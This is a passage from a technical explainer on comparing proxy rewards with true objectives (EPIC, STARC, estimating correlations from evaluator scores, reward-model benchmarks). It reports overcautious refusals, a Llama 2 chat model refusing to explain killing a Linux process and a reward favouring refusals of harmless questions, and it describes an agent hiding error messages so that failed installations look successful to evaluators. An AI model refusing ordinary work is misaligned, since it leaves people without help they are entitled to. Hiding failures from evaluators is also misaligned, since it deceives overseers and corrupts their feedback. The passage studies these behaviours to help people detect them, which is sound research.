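Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the designers choose. If shaping raises the potential of the current state $s$ by 1, the reward for leaving $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms similarly cancel the next state's potential and any constant.

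The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mixture of transitions from one state to the next, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Two rewards with different values can have a distance of 0, so the distance is a *pseudometric* instead of a true metric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this is desirable when the two rewards lead to the same best policies.

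Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward $R$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more common than it is in the coverage distribution. The bound holds whatever the environment's rules are, which is useful if designers don't know which environment the agent will work in.

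### EPIC in practice

EPIC does no better than correlation on the three states. When a reward depends only on the current state, its standard form is $\gamma$ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. With equal weights, EPIC therefore uses the same correlation of 0.999 and gives a distance of 0.026. The regret bound still holds, but if we take $\lVert R\rVert_2$ as the root mean square of the reward, it allows a loss of about 440 points per step. This guarantees nothing, because the true rewards span only 101 points.

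The distance was more useful in a maze where a point has to get round a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards with several methods, trained agents on those rewards, and compared the agents' true returns with the distances. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. They also wrote a reward called Mirage to defeat the distance measure. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

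| Reward | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert policy | EPIC, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
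| Mirage | 0.017 | Below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order with every coverage distribution, and its distances also predicted performance in a second maze where the wall was in a different place. Mirage looked like the best reward of all until the transitions came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Even with that mixture, the episode returns of Mirage and the true reward had a correlation of 0.94.

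Choosing the coverage is therefore difficult, because a narrow distribution misses places like the mirage and a very broad one includes transitions that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a related problem with the standard form of EPIC. It draws states independently, so it has to evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate.

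### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from the guarantee that a distance ought to provide. They call a distance $d$ *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left-hand side is the true return lost by switching to a policy with an equal or higher proxy return. The bracket is the range of true return that policies can attain, so a sound distance limits the loss as a share of that range. This limit covers any such switch, whereas the EPIC bound compares only optimal policies. A distance is *complete* if it also sets a minimum for the worst loss, so a large distance always indicates a real disagreement between the rewards.

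STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with both properties. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each reward into a standard form that removes shaping and also *redistribution* between next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 2 in one and 0 in the other is equivalent to paying 1 in both.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that the scale of the reward no longer matters.
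3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Only shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling preserve the ranking of all policies, so a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

One way to carry out the first step is to pick any fixed policy and replace each reward function with the advantages of the actions under that policy. In the three-state environment, take the policy that always moves, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor close to 1. Staying in the middle state for an extra step earns −1 on the true reward and delays everything else by a step, which loses another 0.97, so its true advantage is −1.97. Its proxy advantage is 5 − 1.03 = 3.97. Staying in the common state has an advantage of −0.97 on the true reward and −1.03 on the proxy. All other advantages are zero. If we scale each reward's pair of nonzero advantages to length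 1, the straight-line distance between the two pairs is 1.87, where 2 would mean exact opposites.

| Chance of leaving the common state | Correlation over states | EPIC (0 to 1) | STARC (0 to 2) | True reward per step after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 1.87 | −1, the worst possible |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.43 | 8.25, the best possible |

Only the STARC distance changes with the environment, but it is still well above zero in the second row, where training on the proxy works perfectly. This is because the two rewards still differ on whether waiting is worse in the middle state or the common state, even though the best policy waits in neither.

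### Why both theorems are true

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, although Gleave and colleagues proved that it limits regret. The results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of attainable returns. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the size of the true reward is about 58, because the goal gives a reward of 100, but policies can only attain average rewards per step between −1 and 0.97. A loss of 1.97 per step is small compared with 58, even though it is the largest loss possible.

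The gap can be as large as we like. Suppose both rewards gave a million points for jumping straight from the common state to the goal, which the environment never allows. No policy's return would change, but this huge shared value would dominate the correlation and push the EPIC distance towards zero. The bound would still hold because the size of the reward would grow as well.

The papers also reach different conclusions about completeness, because each STARC distance is defined for a particular environment. According to Gleave and colleagues, no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. A STARC distance does give a lower bound in its own environment. If actions have no effect there, the standard form of every reward is zero, so the distance between any two rewards is zero too.

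This dependence is a disadvantage if the environment changes after the measurement. Designers can estimate the distance without knowing the environment's rules in advance, but they need samples from the environment where the agent will work.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same type of norm. Another norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of norms lowered the correlation for an EPIC-style distance to 0.052.

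The estimates were much rougher in a continuous task with a simulated arm. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. Noise probably inflated all the estimates, since the calculation adds up absolute values. The order was still correct, so designers could use such estimates to choose between proxies but not to decide whether any of them is close enough. The theorems apply only to environments with finitely many states and actions.

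### Choosing a comparison

| Comparison | What it needs | What it guarantees | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Both returns for a sample of episodes | Nothing by itself | Training favours behaviour that is rare in the sample |
| Rank order | The order of the episodes on both returns | The same best choice among certain outcomes, if the orders match for all of them | Policies mix outcomes, so sizes matter |
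| Unhackability | Both expected returns for every policy in a set | Raising the proxy return never lowers the true return within the set | A tiny or irrelevant reversal fails a useful proxy, and a constant proxy passes |
| EPIC | Both rewards for single transitions, and a coverage distribution | A limit on regret under any environment rules, relative to the size of the reward | The agent can rarely collect the largest rewards, or the coverage misses a loophole |
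| STARC | Both rewards for single transitions, and samples from the environment | Upper and lower limits on the worst loss, relative to the attainable range | The rewards disagree only about policies that training would avoid, or the environment changes |

When designers can calculate the true reward for every transition and know where the agent will work, STARC is the best of the five for spotting a dangerous proxy. However, its constant $U$ can differ between environments, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of lost return. EPIC is better when the rules may change, as long as its coverage includes the places an agent might learn to exploit.

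Many true objectives apply only to a whole episode. People can often judge whether a house is clean at the end of the day without being able to score each movement of a cleaning robot. In that case the designers can't calculate EPIC or STARC, but they can still correlate the proxy's episode returns with people's scores.

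## How can the correlation be estimated when the true objective cannot be observed?

Designers can have people score a sample of the episodes the reference policy produces, then correlate those scores with the proxy's returns. The result estimates the correlation over all the episodes the policy would produce. If people could score every episode, designers could train the agent on those scores and wouldn't need a proxy.

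### Thirty scored episodes

Suppose an expert scores 30 episodes, as many as Pan and colleagues used for each of their correlations, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy returns. Another 30 episodes would have given a different number. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation,

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Near 1, the sampling errors of $r$ are lopsided, because $r$ cannot go any higher. The errors of $z$ are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ episodes. The 95% confidence interval takes three steps:

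1. Convert $r=0.8$ to $z=1.10$.
2. With 30 episodes the standard deviation is 0.192. Go 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.38, in each direction, which gives a range from 0.72 to 1.48.
3. Convert both ends back with $r=(e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$, which gives 0.62 and 0.90.

This range is wide enough to change a decision. Under the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a correlation over steps, the proxy gain needed to guarantee an improvement is 44% of the largest possible gain if the correlation is 0.90, but 78% if it is 0.62. The interval narrows slowly as more episodes are scored. It runs from 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 episodes and from 0.78 to 0.82 with 1,000.

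The formula assumes that the designers picked the episodes at random, that the episodes are independent, and that the two returns are jointly normal. Episodes from language models are often not independent. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared a proxy's scores with an expert's on 16 answers to each of 50 or 60 prompts. Answers to the same prompt are similar, so 800 answers to 50 prompts contain less information than 800 independent episodes. To account for this, Ye and Benton estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the prompts and the answers. They found that measuring the correlation cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 samples.

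### Disasters that the sample misses

If one episode in a thousand is a disaster, 97% of samples of 30 episodes will contain none. Suppose the proxy and true returns have a correlation of 0.8 over ordinary episodes, and a disaster has an average proxy return but a true return 50 standard deviations below the ordinary mean. The correlation over all episodes is 0.43, but most samples of 30 would give a value near 0.8, with a confidence interval that excludes 0.43. The interval is wrong because the true returns are far from normally distributed, which the designers can't tell from the sample.

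If the expert scores thirty episodes and all are harmless, the disaster rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes, the expert would have to score about 3,000. Designers can improve their chances by also scoring the episodes with the highest proxy returns, since training favours those. But they should leave these episodes out of the correlation, because a sample picked for extreme returns can give a different value from a random one.

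### Noise in the scores

Experts don't always give the same episode the same score. If a score equals the true return plus a random error that is unrelated to either return, the error leaves the covariance with the proxy unchanged but spreads the scores more widely. The measured correlation is therefore too low:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}.$$

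In one of Ye and Benton's experiments, the language model Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert and graded short stories out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the stories' true quality has a standard deviation of 10. A true correlation of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.72. If the standard deviation of quality were only 5 points, it would be measured as 0.57. The measured correlation can therefore fall during training because the stories have become more alike, even if the proxy is as good as before.

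Designers can estimate the noise by having the expert grade some episodes twice, then correct for it by dividing the measured correlation by the fraction in the formula. After that, grading new episodes usually improves the estimate more than regrading old ones. With 120 gradings, an expert could grade 120 stories once or 30 stories four times. If the noise is 5, the spread in quality is 10 and the true correlation is 0.8, the corrected interval is about 0.69 to 0.89 with 120 stories and 0.59 to 0.92 with 30.

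When the proxy is also a language model, its scores vary too, but the grading is easy to repeat. Ye and Benton averaged three or six proxy gradings of each answer, which raised the correlation with the expert.

The correction works only for random errors. If the expert and the proxy both overrate long answers, the measured correlation is too high, and more gradings won't reveal the problem.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

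Evaluators can make consistent errors simply because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a sign of success, a failed installation with hidden errors gets a better score than one with visible errors.

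Suppose 10 installations include 4 successes, 3 failures with visible errors and 3 failures with hidden errors. The evaluator gives 1 to every log that shows no errors and 0 to the rest. A proxy that matches these scores exactly has a correlation of 1 with them, but only 0.53 with actual success. Scoring more installations the same way would make the designers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

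Lang and colleagues analyse what training on such feedback does. They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the episode by the return expected under that belief. Call the average of this apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ and the average true return $J(\pi)$. An episode has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is and an underestimation error if it looks worse. With $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ as the average sizes of these errors,

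$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a standard learning algorithm with unlimited comparisons ends up maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$. A policy that is best on $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not on $J$ has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than one that is best on $J$ but not on $J_{\text{obs}}$, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, a smaller underestimation error, which they call *overjustification*, or both.

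In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood memories of cleaning the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Walking through the living room with a broom so his parents could see him working is overjustification, because it slowed the cleaning and disturbed their television watching. Emmons says the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or intends, since an agent can learn such behaviour by trial and error.

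Overjustification makes the agent do the task less well, but Filan points out that designers who worry about what their agent is doing might welcome the extra information it provides. The information also makes the evaluators' scores more accurate, so a correlation calculated from them is more trustworthy.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

If designers know what an evaluator believed, they may be able to correct the evaluator's scores. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of two small installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three of the four versions, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

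The failure came from an ambiguity that more feedback cannot remove. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log, the evaluator considers them equally likely, and the log gets a score of 5. The outcomes could be worth 5 each, or one could be worth 0 and the other 10. If the designers pick the wrong pair of values, training may still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

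People are unlikely to hold beliefs about every detail of an episode. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using a few features that people care about. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the same sum, calculated with the strengths they believe they saw.

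Their method suits the grasping robot that hovered between the camera and the object. Suppose an evaluator gives one video 10 points because they believe the hand grasped the ball, and another video 4 points because they believe the hand grasped the ball but also knocked over a cup. A grasp is then worth 10 and knocking over the cup −6. If the hand in the first video was only hovering, the designers can replace its score of 10 with 0 before they calculate the correlation. But if the evaluator believes that every grasp also knocks over a cup, the designers can learn only the total of 4 from the scores. They can determine each feature's value only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across videos to separate the features.

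Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical. They acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, and they suggest adapting large pretrained models to build a belief model flexible enough to include the real one.

A simpler check is to give evaluators full information about a random subset of episodes, such as a second camera angle or the complete log, and see how their scores change. Another option is to compare the proxy with a different reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) rescored its trained language models with reward models that hadn't been used in training. One training reward favoured refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the second reward model penalised the same refusals. The fault affected every training method compared, but it didn't show up on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful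 and refusing was correct. A disagreement between two reward models doesn't show which is wrong, and two models with the same fault won't disagree, so someone still has to read the answers.

### Checking again during training

Even an accurate estimate becomes outdated once training changes the agent's behaviour. Designers can ask the expert to score new episodes periodically during training, and stop when the expert's scores fall while the proxy's keep rising. They then update the proxy with the new feedback before continuing.

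Ye and Benton tested this cycle on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment on a research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the proxy was a grader based on the same model as the writer. The expert gave each answer a score and a detailed critique.

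They first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 samples. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The table gives the share of that gain that each kind of proxy achieved, and how many fewer expert samples it needed.

| How the proxy used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (expert scores only decided when to stop) | 8% | 39% |
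| Through rewritten grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning on the expert's gradings | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

To improve the grading instructions, the researchers showed the expert model examples of its own grading and the proxy's, then had it write a rubric. They generated 10 or 20 versions and combined the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's. During training, they collected about 100 expert scores every 50 steps and updated the rubric once the average expert score had fallen significantly. Later updates helped little. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original proxy.

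These checks take fewer samples than measuring the correlation again, because they only estimate an average. If the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 1 point, which is small compared with a possible gain of 39 points. Even so, most of the expert samples in the rubric experiments were used for these checks and for choosing between proxies.

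The fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps without waiting for a decline. The critiques were essential, because a proxy trained only on the expert's scores began to mislead the story writer within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. Feedback on the writer's later stories also mattered. When the researchers retrained the writer from scratch, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, trained only on feedback about the untrained writer's stories, did not.

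Ye and Benton calculated the correlation separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. Otherwise, a topic that leads to good stories could raise both graders' scores and produce a correlation even if they disagreed about which story on that topic was best. In a simplified calculation for one small training step, the expert's score rises whenever this correlation is positive. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell while the calculation usually still predicted a rise. This may be because incoherent or overlong answers can make the score collapse suddenly. The correlation was more useful for choosing between proxies made in similar ways, since the proxy with the higher correlation usually worked better.

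Ye and Benton used language models as the experts, which they describe as a simplification of real expert preferences. They tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. A human expert might take far longer to write thousands of critiques, so the savings could matter more in practice, but they might also be smaller.

### Does accuracy on comparisons predict a better policy?

Developers of language models often have comparisons instead of scores, so they measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that it did not see in training. If the reward model's scores and the true scores are jointly normal and the pairs are random, this accuracy depends directly on the correlation:

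$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward models developers train usually reach a maximum accuracy of 60% to 75%, which would correspond to correlations between 0.31 and 0.71. The real correlation could be higher, because people's choices are noisy, or lower, if the test pairs are unusually easy to tell apart. They also argued that developers assumed, without proving it, that reward-model scores are linked to the quality of the trained model. Their examples of what can go wrong include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

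Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found a case where the less accurate reward worked better. They built a reward from simple measurements, which gave higher scores to long, relevant answers without repetition for open-ended questions, and to answers close to a reference answer for factual ones. This simple reward scored the preferred answer higher in 59.5% of test pairs, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM-13B, a trained reward model. On one of two training datasets, the language model trained on the simple reward still won more of its comparisons on a standard test (37.2%, against 34.1% with UltraRM-13B), and it was also better at following instructions on other tasks. On the other dataset, training with UltraRM-13B gave the better result on that standard test (28.0% against 23.4%), though the simple reward did better on two others.

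Kim and Seo also compared the average proxy reward with a stronger reward model's score every 500 training steps. For a reward based only on length, the correlation across these checkpoints was −0.77 on one dataset and −0.52 on the other. For their full reward, it was 0.92 and 0.86. This correlation directly measures whether training on the proxy helped, but it can't be computed until training is under way. It can also change during training. With the length reward, the stronger model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps before it fell.

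The most detailed recent test is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to each choose the best of 16 answers to every question in other tests. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results on those tests was 0.87. A strong link is plausible here because Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this way of choosing answers, called best-of-N sampling.

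The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tests before PPO training. Reward models are also adapted from language models, and the table groups the reward models by whether they share a lineage with the model being trained.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Trained model's average |
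|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the language model. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained language model's average score is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst reward model. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model but can't rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

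Other results are more favourable to accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports average scores on four tests for the same language model trained with different Skywork reward models. An older reward model, which scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2, led to an average of 34.4. Two newer ones, which scored 75.5 and 84.1, led to averages of 38.2 and 40.9. The order is the same on both measures, but the first two reward models led to averages nearly 4 points apart despite having almost equal benchmark scores.

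*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still summarised the research as showing that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not necessarily lead to robust alignment. Some benchmark designers now test this link. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses each reward model to train the same small language model (half a billion parameters), then compares the ranking of the resulting models with the reward models' ranking on the benchmark. Developers could run a similar test before an expensive training run, but the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that they should use a small model from the same lineage as the one they intend to train.
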